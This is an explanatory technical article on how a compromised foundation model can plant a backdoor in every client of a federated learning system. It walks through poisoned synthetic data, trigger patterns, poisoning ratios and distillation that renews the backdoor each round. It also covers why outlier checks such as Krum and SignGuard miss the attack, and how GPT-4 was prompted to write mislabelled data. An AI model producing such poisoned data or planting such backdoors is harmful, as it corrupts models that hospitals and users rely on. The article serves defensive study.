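# Backdoors from a Compromised Foundation Model in Federated Learning: How They Spread, Why Outlier Checks Miss Them, and How to Defend

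## Federated learning, foundation models and backdoors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to hand over. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model to a server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, since photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect.

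Suppose ten hospitals want a classifier that sorts scans into ten classes. Each has too few scans to train a good one alone, and privacy law prevents them from pooling their data. The coordinating server therefore uses an image generator to make 10,000 artificial labelled scans, trains a starting model on them, and sends it to all ten hospitals, which improve it on their own patients' scans. The hospitals are hypothetical, but the setup is close to an experiment in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024), in which ten clients started from a classifier pre-trained on 10,000 images of everyday objects from OpenAI's generator DALL-E. If someone tampers with the generator, all ten hospitals start from a tampered model, even though they are honest and their own data is clean.

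### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server chooses some or all of the clients and sends each of them the current model. Each client trains that model for a few passes over its own examples and returns the result. The server averages what comes back, and the average is the model for the next round. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, and Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe it as the most widely used rule for combining clients' work. Clients with more data count for more:

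$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared model, $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the model that client $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients in the round.

For example, suppose three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 scans train a shared model, and one of its parameters starts the round at 0.40. The hospitals return values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90 for that parameter. The server weights each value by the hospital's share of the scans, so the new value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.45. A real model has millions of parameters, and the server does the same calculation for each.

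The server gets the same result by averaging the client updates, which are the changes each client made to the model it received. The updates are +0.10, −0.20 and +0.50, and their weighted average is +0.05, so the new value is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. The server is therefore adding an average change to a model every client already had, and whatever was in that model stays there unless the clients' training happens to remove it.

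FedAvg relies on clients starting every round from the same model, so a designer cannot drop the shared starting point as a precaution. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 examples and averaged their parameters. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

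*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates *cross-silo* from *cross-device* systems, a distinction that recurs in the literature and affects how an attack plays out. A cross-silo system typically has 2 to 100 clients, such as hospitals or banks, which are almost always available and can all take part in each round. A cross-device system may have up to ten billion phones or sensors. Only a fraction are reachable at any moment, the server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, and a given device will probably take part in a training task only once.

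The other distinction is how the data is distributed among the clients. If the examples were assigned at random, each client would hold a small but representative sample of the whole, and the data would be *IID* (independent and identically distributed). Data from real clients is usually *non-IID*, since a children's hospital and a cardiac clinic, for example, see different patients. Experimenters typically imitate this by giving each client an uneven share of the classes. Li and colleagues drew the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven they are. For images they set it to 0.1, which makes the shares very uneven.

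### Why a foundation model comes in

A foundation model is a large model that its developer has trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Examples include GPT-4 and Llama for text, and DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for images. In federated learning, clients often have too little data to train well from scratch. Their data may also be so uneven that their models diverge, and the server, which never sees the raw data, often has no suitable public dataset for reconciling them. A foundation model can supply either pretrained weights or a synthetic labelled dataset, so that training starts from a better model and needs fewer rounds.

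The best-documented deployment is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a large language model, PaLM 2-S, to select web text of the kind people might discuss on their phones and to generate about 40 million chat conversations. They pre-trained a small next-word predictor, with about 6 million parameters, on the resulting 166 GB. Before any federated training, its accuracy on real users' typing in the United States was 0.145, compared with 0.118 for the same predictor pre-trained on ordinary web text, a relative gain of 22.8%. During federated training on users' phones, it reached an accuracy of 0.17 after about 600 rounds, while the older method needed about 1,100. In India the initial gain was 19.0%, but the two predictors became about equally accurate during federated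 training.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) lists synthetic data from language models among the methods behind Gboard's current models. It also reports that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data now use federated learning with differential privacy (a technique that limits each client's influence and adds noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person). *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of synthetic data to make training pairs for a much larger model that corrects typing errors, using a small federated model to judge which examples resemble real typing. The improved model gained between 2.47% and 7.18% on key measures in live tests. Because synthetic data can be reused in this way, a flaw in one dataset could end up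 in several products.

Xu and Zhang point out that developers can inspect synthetic data before training on it, an advantage over data that stays on phones. But 40 million conversations are too many to read, so in practice the checks have to be automated. The risk also depends on where the generator comes from. Google used its own, so an attacker would have to get at Google's model or its prompts. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) considers a more exposed operator, whose server takes an already compromised language model from an open-source platform.

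Cross-silo projects tend to share weights instead. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how three United States nuclear-weapons laboratories continued training Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on documents split evenly among the laboratories. They have since used the same workflow on proprietary data. A separate project fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B across four supercomputers and deliberately made the data non-IID by giving each one different kinds of chemistry task. After eight rounds, the loss on test data had fallen from 1.39 to 0.37, and the combined model beat every facility's own model. In each project, every site started from the same downloaded weights. These projects show that the precondition for the attack, a single model from which every client starts, exists in production, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked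 such a system.

Google has moved some of Gboard's training to a different design, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones upload encrypted training data, and servers train the model inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. The system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days for one Japanese model. Google still calls this federated learning, but phones no longer send model updates, so any rule that compares updates would have to run inside the sealed environment. Li and colleagues assume the older design, in which clients train locally and send their models to the server.

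### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is behaviour that a model has learned but shows only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In the hospital example, the trigger could be a small square in the corner of a scan. The classifier works normally on scans without the square but labels any scan with it "healthy", whatever else the scan shows.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and an attacker wants it to stay high to avoid suspicion. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. In the ten-client experiment of Li and colleagues, with IID data, clean accuracy was 81.66% with the compromised generator and 81.60% without it, so an operator who checked only clean accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. The attack success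 rate was 93.83% with the compromised generator and 1.96% without it.

The 1.96% arises because even a model with no backdoor misclassifies some inputs as the attacker's class. With non-IID data in the same setting, the rate without any attack was 11.25%. An attack success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for an unattacked model trained in the same way.

The *poisoning ratio*, the share of training examples that carry the backdoor, is also confusing because studies use different denominators. Li and colleagues report a ratio of 20%, meaning 20% of each class other than the attacker's target. In a dataset of 10,000 images split equally into ten classes, that is 200 images from each of nine classes, for a total of 1,800, or 18% of the dataset. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* counts the percentage within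 a single victim class, so 20% of the same dataset would be 200 images, or 2% of the whole, a ninth as many.

### The client-side attack

Most defences in federated learning address an older threat, in which the attacker controls a few clients. The attacker adds mislabelled examples containing a trigger to those clients' training data, or alters their models directly, and the backdoor enters the shared model through the server's averaging.

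Averaging dilutes such an attack. In the three-hospital example, the smallest hospital holds a tenth of the data, so its update of +0.50 moves the shared parameter by only 0.05. An attacker who controls that hospital can compensate by multiplying the update by ten. The server then receives +5.00 alongside +0.10 and −0.20, and the parameter jumps from 0.40 to 0.90. The larger update has more effect, but it also differs sharply from the others. Outlier-based defences use that difference to detect attacks. Krum, for example, keeps a client update that is close to the others and discards the rest.

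Li and colleagues ran a client-side attack for comparison, without any defence in place. They strengthened it by amplifying the attacker's updates by 300% and by slipping triggered examples into the dataset the server used when it merged the clients' models, so an attacker with access to clients alone would probably have done worse. The attack success rates, in per cent, were these:

| Setting | Images | Client data | No attack | Client-side attack |
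|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10 | IID | 1.96 | 40.58 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 11.25 | 29.44 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100 | IID | 0.33 | 63.87 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 0.41 | 19.60 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-10 | IID | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 7.63 | 8.08 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100 | IID | 0.52 | 7.28 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 0.53 | 2.65 |

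CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The attack barely worked across many devices. Li and colleagues suggest that the server seldom selected a compromised client, which is plausible. In a real deployment, the server should select one even less often, since their cross-device systems had only 20 or 100 clients.

In the cross-silo rows, uneven data made the attack less successful on both image collections, which seems to conflict with the common claim, made by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues in their survey, that non-IID data makes poisoning easier. Both can be true, because they argue in part that uneven data weakens defences: a malicious update is harder to pick out when honest clients already differ a lot. This experiment had no defence, so it could not test that part of their argument.

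### Two meanings of "clean"

In a client-side attack, somebody's local data or local model is bad. In the attack through a foundation model, every client's own data is clean, in the sense that it contains no poisoned examples, and the clients train on it honestly. The poison lies in the shared model or in its synthetic dataset. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, describe the difference as one of direction. The older attack starts with a few clients and infects the server's model, whereas the newer one starts with the server's model and infects all the clients, whose updates then look alike. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) adds that the attacker need not take a full part in the federated training. (Xi Li is an author both of the paper with Bi and of the ten-client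 experiment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

"Clean" has another meaning in the wider literature on poisoning, and confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions about defences. In *clean-label* poisoning, the poisoned examples carry correct labels, so a picture of a cat with a trigger in it still has the label "cat". The foundation-model attacks described above use wrong labels. Li and colleagues gave every triggered image the label of the attacker's target class, whatever it showed, and *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* likewise has the compromised model mislabel the triggered examples. The clients' data is clean, but the labels in the synthetic dataset are wrong, so a defender can look for mismatches between labels and content. This check would find no mismatches in a clean-label version of the attack.

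## Tracing how one compromised model reaches every client

Anyone securing a federated system should first find every point where a foundation model's weights or outputs enter training. The four common ones are the starting weights, synthetic data for pre-training, the dataset the server uses for distillation, and foundation-model weights that the server mixes in when it combines the clients' updates. The first two act once, before federated training begins. The other two act in every round, which affects how long a backdoor lasts.

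### Where a foundation model enters

**Starting weights.** The server downloads a pretrained model and sends it to the clients, as the three nuclear-weapons laboratories did with Llama 3. If the weights contain a backdoor, every client has it before the first round. A defender can inspect only the weights, because this route uses no synthetic dataset.

**Synthetic data for pre-training.** *GPT-FL* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the method on which the first attack experiments were modelled. Clients tell the server the names of their classes. A language model expands each name into fuller descriptions, and an image generator (here, Stable Diffusion) turns these into labelled images. The server trains a classifier on the images and sends it to the clients, who never see the images. On a collection of flower photographs with very uneven client data, GPT-FL reached 70.56% accuracy,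 compared with 30.30% for ordinary FedAvg. The method uses two foundation models, so an operator who checks only the image generator would miss a language model that writes bad descriptions.

**The distillation dataset.** Averaging parameters works only if all clients use the same architecture, and it can work poorly when their data is uneven. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (Lin, Kong and colleagues, 2020) adds a second step, called FedDF. After averaging, the server trains the resulting model to imitate the clients' averaged outputs on a shared dataset, which may come from a generator. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, FedDF reached 80% accuracy in 28 rounds, while FedAvg needed 97. The server uses the shared dataset in every round, so any poisoned data in it affects every round.

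FedDF needs each client's individual model, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it is incompatible with secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the client updates. An operator who runs secure aggregation can rule out this form of distillation. In a variant called FedMD, the clients download the shared dataset and do the distillation themselves.

**Weights mixed in at aggregation.** Park, Pranav and colleagues (2024), in *FedBaF*, keep the foundation model on the server and blend its weights into the clients' average after every round:

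$$w_{t+1} = \frac{w'_{t+1} + f_t\, w_{pre}}{1 + f_t}$$

Here $w'_{t+1}$ is the clients' average, $w_{pre}$ is the foundation model's weights, and $f_t$ sets how much those weights influence the mix. In the first round $f_t$ lies between 1 and 2, so the foundation model contributes between a half and two-thirds of the mix. After that, $f_t$ falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the round number, and it also depends on how much the clients' latest training changed the model. If that change stayed as large as in the first round, the foundation model would still contribute 9% to 17% in the hundredth round. Usually the change shrinks as training settles, so the foundation model's share falls faster.

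Park and colleagues designed FedBaF to keep a proprietary model secret from clients and tested it against malicious clients who shuffled their labels. When half the clients were malicious and trained five times as long as normal, accuracy on one image task fell by 6.0% with the foundation model and by 11.8% without it. The foundation model acts as an anchor, so a compromised one would presumably hold its backdoor in place too, and clients could not inspect a model they never receive. The factor $f_t$ also rises when client updates change the model sharply, so a disturbance among the clients would increase the compromised model's influence.

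FedBaF may limit the damage because the server leaves out the foundation model's input and output layers if they differ from those of the federated model. A backdoor that makes the model classify triggered scans as "healthy" depends partly on an output layer with that class, which the clients would train from scratch if the server left it out. A backdoor in the inner layers could still survive. This is an inference from the algorithm, without experimental evidence.

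### A compromised prompt or compromised weights

The evidence that a compromised generator can infect a federation comes mainly from three papers, all co-written by Xi Li, Chen Wu and Jiaqi Wang. In two of them, the workshop paper *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* and *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, the server obtains an open-source language model that an attacker has already compromised through a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every query). In the third, by Li and colleagues, the attacker gains access to the server's queries and inserts instructions into them.

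In practice, all three used GPT-4 without changing its weights. The malicious instructions specified the trigger, the target class and the share of examples to poison, and included a few demonstrations. GPT-4 followed the pattern because language models can learn a task from demonstrations in their input, an ability called in-context learning.

A compromised prompt and compromised weights pose different problems for a defender. The operator can look for a malicious prompt in templates, configuration files and the software that forwards queries, and once the malicious text is removed, the model returns clean data. If the weights are compromised, the data would be poisoned even if the operator's prompts were clean. The open-source scenario fits compromised weights better, because a system prompt is not part of a model's weights and would have to arrive in an accompanying file or application.

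The experiments therefore show that GPT-4 could produce poisoned data on instruction, and that a poisoned dataset can spread a backdoor through a federation. They did not test whether an attacker could alter a generator's weights so that an ordinary request yields enough examples with the right trigger and the wrong label. Once such a dataset exists, though, the backdoor spreads the same way regardless of how the data was produced.

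Another weakness is that one of the image experiments may not have tested a compromised generator. In these experiments, GPT-4 supplied the descriptions and labels, and DALL-E drew the pictures. The workshop paper used a trigger that an image generator can easily draw, a tennis ball next to a dog, with the label "cat". *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* used a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of the image. A written description seems unlikely to make DALL-E place such an exact mark, and the paper does not say whether the researchers added it to finished images. If they did, that experiment tested a poisoned dataset instead.

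### How much poison the dataset contains

In the main image experiment by Li and colleagues, a poisoning ratio of 20% in each non-target class came to 1,800 of 10,000 images, all with the target label. If these replaced clean images, the target class grew from 1,000 images to 2,800, and every other class shrank to 800. The trigger was then in 64% of the target class. Counting the labels would reveal the imbalance unless the attacker evened out the classes.

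The same 20% comes to 1,500 of 10,000 examples in AG-News, a collection of news articles in four classes, and 1,980 in CIFAR-100.

Smaller amounts of poisoned data also worked. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio from 1% to 20%, and the attack success rate exceeded 80% at ratios above 10%, or 900 images. In the FedMD experiments of *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, a ratio of 5% was enough for a success rate of about 75%. That paper's threat model describes poison in a single victim class, but its experiments poisoned every non-target class, so 5% means 450 images.

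The share of poisoned examples in the workshop paper is less certain. The paper gives a ratio of 20%, but the instructions in its appendix specify 10% of the examples. The two figures agree for the two-class movie reviews if the 20% counts only the half outside the target class, but they don't agree for AG-News.

### From the server to the clients and back

Li and colleagues use the synthetic dataset for both pre-training and distillation. Their experiment has three stages, and the last two repeat for 50 rounds.

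To initialise federated learning, the server trains a classifier on the synthetic dataset, making 150 passes for images and 50 for text. The classifier learns both to recognise the ordinary classes and to give the target class whenever the trigger is present. The server then sends the classifier to every client.

**Client training.** Each selected client makes five passes over its own clean data. None of that data contains the trigger, so no example directly trains the model to ignore it. Training can still weaken the backdoor because it changes parameters the backdoor depends on.

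**Server fusion.** The server averages the returned models and then refines the average by distillation on the synthetic dataset. Bi and Li also identify fusion as the point at which poisoned synthetic data infects the global model. The server adjusts its model to minimise this loss:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(G(x),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(G(x)/\tau),\,\sigma(\bar g(x)/\tau)\big)\Big]$$

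$D$ is the synthetic dataset, $x$ is an example and $y$ is its label. $G(x)$ is the server model's raw score for each class, and $\bar g(x)$ is the average of the clients' raw scores. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities.

The term with CE, the cross-entropy, penalises the server's model for giving the label a low probability. For example, a scan that shows a fracture and has the trigger in its corner is labelled "healthy" in the poisoned dataset. If the model gives "healthy" a probability of 10%, the penalty is −ln(0.1) = 2.30. At 90%, it is 0.11. This term trains the backdoor into the server's model directly, whatever the clients' models do.

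The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how far the server's probabilities are from the clients' average, and it does not use the label. The server's model therefore learns to do what the clients' models do, whether they respond to the trigger or classify the scan correctly.

The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms of the loss. Li and colleagues set it to 0.2, so the clients' outputs counted for more than the labels. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the less likely classes matter, and $\tau^2$ keeps the size of the term comparable when the temperature changes. Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1, so it had no effect.

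Some arithmetic shows how the label term can create a backdoor where none existed. Lin and colleagues measure the divergence from the clients' output to the server's. In that form, with $\tau = 1$, the loss on a single example is lowest when the server's probability for the labelled class is

$$p = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,q$$

where $q$ is the clients' probability for that class. Suppose the clients start without a backdoor and give "healthy" a probability of 1% for the triggered fracture. The best value for the server's model is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8%. The server sends this model back to the clients. If their training left that probability unchanged, the next rounds would give 36.6%, 49.3% and 59.4%, and the model would be calling the fracture healthy by the fourth round.

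Real training is slower, because the server makes only five passes per round and client training may undo some of the change. Li and colleagues also write the divergence in the opposite direction, which gives smaller steps but the same tendency.

The original FedDF has no label term, so $\alpha = 0$ and the formula gives 1% in every round. Distillation without labels can preserve a backdoor that the clients already have, but it should not create one from wrong labels. An operator who distils on synthetic data should therefore check whether the loss uses the labels.

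### How well the attack worked without defences

In the cross-device system with IID data, the attack through the foundation model had a success rate of 96.36% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.96% for the client-side attack. In the cross-silo system the rates were 93.83% and 40.58%. Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with clients whose models had different architectures, although the differences were confined to a few added layers near the output. The attack success rates, in per cent, were these:

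| Setting | Images | Client data | Foundation-model attack, same architecture | Foundation-model attack, mixed architectures | Client-side attack, mixed architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-device | CIFAR-10 | IID | 96.36 | 96.45 | 4.73 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 93.54 | 92.47 | 8.05 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100 | IID | 89.58 | 89.36 | 5.06 |
| Cross-device | CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 81.64 | 85.23 | 4.30 |
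| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10 | IID | 93.83 | 93.77 | 33.03 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-10 | non-IID | 92.13 | 92.69 | 24.05 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100 | IID | 87.31 | 88.13 | 29.29 |
| Cross-silo | CIFAR-100 | non-IID | 83.37 | 86.89 | 22.34 |

The number of clients has little effect on the attack through the foundation model, because every client receives the backdoor at the start. The AG-News experiments covered only cross-silo systems, and success rates were lower, between 71.00% and 79.17%. There was no client-side attack on text for comparison.

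*Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* tested a simpler design, in which the server pre-trained a classifier on poisoned data and the clients then trained it for 50 rounds of FedAvg with no distillation. In the cross-device system, the server sampled 15 of 100 clients per round. The attack through the foundation model succeeded on 93.76% to 96.09% of triggered news articles, while the client-side attack succeeded on about 7%. On SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences with two classes, the foundation-model attack succeeded more than 99% of the time and the client-side attack about 65%. On CIFAR-10, the foundation-model attack was weaker, at 74.43% with IID data and 78.59% with non-IID data. The paper attributes this to the narrower backdoor, which applied only to dogs.

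In cross-silo systems, the client-side attack did about as well on text. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* also compared the two attacks on text, using FedMD with five clients. The table gives the success rate of the attack through the foundation model first and that of the client-side attack second, in per cent:

| Text data | Client data | FedAvg, ten clients | FedMD, mixed architectures | FedMD, same architecture |
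|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IID | 99.77 / 100.00 | 73.02 / 83.06 | 92.61 / 94.68 |
| SST-2 | non-IID | 99.77 / 100.00 | 63.92 / 74.10 | 76.94 / 65.13 |
| AG-News | IID | 95.57 / 98.92 | 61.13 / 80.29 | 49.91 / 78.83 |
| AG-News | non-IID | 98.98 / 98.54 | 19.82 / 41.85 | 75.82 / 48.54 |

The client-side attack had the higher rate in nine of the twelve comparisons. With only a few clients, the compromised one takes part in every round and holds a substantial share of the data. Operators of small text-classification federations therefore cannot drop client-side protections to focus on the foundation model.

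The attack's success rate on non-IID AG-News differs widely between mixed and identical architectures (19.82% in one case and 75.82% in the other), so the FedMD paper's description of the attack as consistent across them is hard to accept. Some of the differences between settings may be chance, because the experiments used five clients and the paper reports only one figure for each setting.

On CIFAR-10, the FedMD attack was more reliable, with success rates between 79.39% and 87.43% when architectures were mixed. With non-IID data, it also lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points in both cross-device and cross-silo systems. An operator might notice this drop, but only if they had a run without the attack for comparison.

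One of the FedMD comparisons probably exaggerates the advantage of the foundation-model route. To help the client-side attacker, the researchers added triggered examples with correct labels to the shared dataset. In the cross-device system with IID movie reviews from SST-2, the client-side attack then succeeded on only 0.13% of triggered reviews, compared with 32.61% for an unattacked model. SST-2 has only two classes and the target was "negative", so the correctly labelled triggered reviews were presumably all positive. The models would have learned to associate the trigger with positive reviews, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

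In FedMD, the clients' private data is clean, but they also download the poisoned dataset and train on it. A client could therefore inspect that dataset, whereas in GPT-FL only the server can.

### One action by the attacker, repeated exposure

Li and colleagues call their attack "one-time", and the attacker does act only once, but the system uses the poisoned dataset at both initialisation and distillation. To see which use mattered, they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. In the cross-silo system with IID CIFAR-10, they replaced the poisoned dataset with a clean one at one stage or the other.

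| Poisoned data at initialisation | Poisoned data in distillation | Attack success rate over 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Above 80% throughout |
| No | Yes | Took about 40 rounds to reach 80% |
| Yes | No | High at first, then declined to about 10% |

When only the initialisation was poisoned, the clients' clean training gradually removed most of the backdoor. When only the distillation was poisoned, the backdoor built up from nothing, much as in the arithmetic above but more slowly. When both were poisoned, the model started with a backdoor and the server renewed it in every round, although the attacker had acted only once. Each triggered image passes through the server's model 150 times in pre-training and another 250 times during the 50 rounds of distillation.

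The FedMD results suggest that the backdoor can be renewed without wrong labels. The clients learned from the labels only at the start and only from their averaged outputs in later rounds, yet the backdoor usually persisted. All the models had started with it, so their averaged outputs still favored the target class.

Clients' training may not remove a backdoor even if the operator uses the synthetic data only for initialisation. The ablation seems to support this as an easy remedy, but in the workshop paper, backdoors that entered only at initialisation still worked after 50 rounds on more than 93% of triggered texts and about three-quarters of triggered images.

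Several differences could explain the conflict:

- In the ablation, the server still distilled in every round, on clean synthetic data. That is extra training without the poison, and the workshop experiments had no such step.
- The clients in the ablation trained much more. Ten clients shared CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so each made five passes over about 5,000 images per round. In the workshop's image experiment, each of 100 clients made three passes over about 500, roughly a seventeenth as much.
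- The workshop's text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, and changed its parameters in much smaller steps. The backdoor may therefore have been harder to dislodge.
- The triggers differed. The text triggers were an odd token or a fixed sentence at the end of the input, and the image trigger was a tennis ball, while the ablation used a small patch.

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The extra clean training seems the most likely explanation for images, where both experiments used the same classifier and learning rate. The safe assumption for an operator is that poisoned distillation data makes a backdoor more durable, but that a backdoor may survive even when the distillation data is clean. The same applies to downloaded starting weights, though the closest evidence for those is these initialisation-only experiments.

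### What changes the attack's strength

Li and colleagues varied several other settings in cross-silo systems. The success rate fell slightly as clients trained more relative to the server's distillation, but stayed above 80% even at a ratio of 2.5 to 1. It also stayed high whether the clients' data was more or less uneven, and changing the temperature made little difference. In the FedMD experiments, using only a fifth of the shared dataset for distillation in each round lowered the success rate by at most 12%. Tuning ordinary training settings is therefore unlikely to protect a system.

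The exception was the label weight $\alpha$. When they raised it beyond 0.6, the success rate fell from 85% to 65%, even though Li and colleagues argue, and the formula above predicts, that more weight on the wrong labels should strengthen the backdoor. They offer no explanation. Perhaps the model learns the trigger from the labels mainly on generated images, while the test applies it to real photographs, and the clients' models, which have trained on real photographs, pass the backdoor on in a form that transfers better. The drop could also be partly noise. The main experiment reached 93.83% with $\alpha$ at 0.2, and the paper gives no error bars. Raising $\alpha$ is not a defence while the result remains unexplained, and a 65% success rate would still be a serious backdoor.

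All of these experiments used small classifiers. ResNet-18, the image model, has about 11 million parameters and DistilBERT about 66 million, while the nuclear-weapons laboratories trained models with up to 70 billion. A larger model might retain a backdoor better, because fine-tuning often changes it less, but these experiments cannot show that. Because they tested only classification, they also provide little evidence about a federated chatbot whose backdoor would produce harmful text.

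No independent group appears to have replicated these results, and no one appears to have repeated them with a generator newer than GPT-4 or DALL-E. A newer language model might refuse to write mislabelled data, or it might follow the malicious instructions more exactly than GPT-4 did. Refusal would help only against a compromised prompt, since an attacker who can alter the weights can also train the model not to refuse.

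## Why outlier checks on client updates miss it

The attack success rates given so far come from systems without any defence. Most published defences for federated learning run on the server when it combines the client updates, and they reject, shrink or outvote updates that differ from the rest. Many work well against client-side attacks. They do little against a compromised shared model, and better tuning is unlikely to help, because the backdoor sits in a part of the model that these defences never compare.

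### How each rule decides what to keep

A client update is a list of numbers, one per parameter. Like an arrow, it has a length, called its norm, and a direction. Outlier checks differ mainly in which of these they measure.

The simplest rule limits the length. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, reasoned that attackers who multiply their updates to survive the averaging will send unusually long ones, so the server can ignore any update longer than a threshold $M$. An attacker who knows the threshold would stay just below it, so they tested a version that shrinks long updates instead:

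$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/M)}$$

With a threshold of 5, the server halves an update of length 10 and leaves an update of length 3 unchanged. In an experiment on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, the server selected 30 clients per round, one of which was always an attacker. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the threshold rarely changed them.

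The server can also clip long updates and add a little random noise. Differential privacy uses the same steps, but with much more noise than is needed to weaken a backdoor. In the digit experiment, clipping at a threshold of 5 did not stop the attack, but adding noise weakened it. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a similar pattern for a client-side attack on CIFAR-10. Clipping alone cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 26%, and a tighter threshold with noise cut it to 16%.

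Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, measures the distances between updates. Suppose $n$ clients send updates and at most $f$ of the clients are malicious. For each update, the server finds the $n-f-2$ closest other updates, written $N(i)$ below, and adds up the squared distances to them:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

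Under Krum, the server applies only the update with the lowest score. The score leaves out the most distant updates because colluding attackers could otherwise send a few extreme ones to shift the group's centre, then place another malicious update at the shifted centre. The proof that Krum works requires $2f + 2 < n$, so with ten clients it covers at most three attackers.

Li and colleagues use the name ClipCluster for ClippedClustering, a rule from *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023). The server first shortens any update longer than the median length of all the updates it has received since training began. It then measures the angle between each pair of updates, splits the updates into two groups by direction, and averages the larger group.

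SignGuard, from *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), combines two filters. The first discards updates shorter than a tenth of the median length or longer than three times the median. The second takes a random tenth of the parameters and computes the share of positive, negative and zero values in each update. It then clusters updates with similar shares and keeps the largest cluster. The server takes the updates that pass both filters, shortens any that exceed the median length, and averages them. Checking signs helps because some attackers shift every parameter by an amount small enough to look normal, yet the shifts turn many positive values negative.

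RFOUT filters outliers. Bi and Li group it with Krum, ClipCluster and SignGuard as methods that select the most reliable updates from all participants.

All six defences assume that harm comes from a minority of unusual updates. ClippedClustering and SignGuard require fewer than half the clients to be malicious, and Krum's condition is slightly stricter. A fixed threshold can work without an honest majority, but only if the harmful updates are long. Blanchard and colleagues also assume, in a footnote, that the server is reliable, and Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot corrupt it. A compromised shared model breaks that assumption, so it falls outside the conditions the rules were designed for.

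Even client-side attackers can defeat some of these rules by making their updates look ordinary. Xu and colleagues tested an attack called A Little Is Enough, which moves each parameter by a small multiple of the normal spread between clients. They showed that such an update can be closer to the true average than some honest updates. With 10 of 50 clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.14% to 42.58% under Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one, while SignGuard kept it at 92.93%. But this attack, like all the others in the SignGuard and ClippedClustering papers, tries to ruin the model's accuracy. Good results against these attacks are weak evidence of protection against a backdoor, which leaves accuracy intact.

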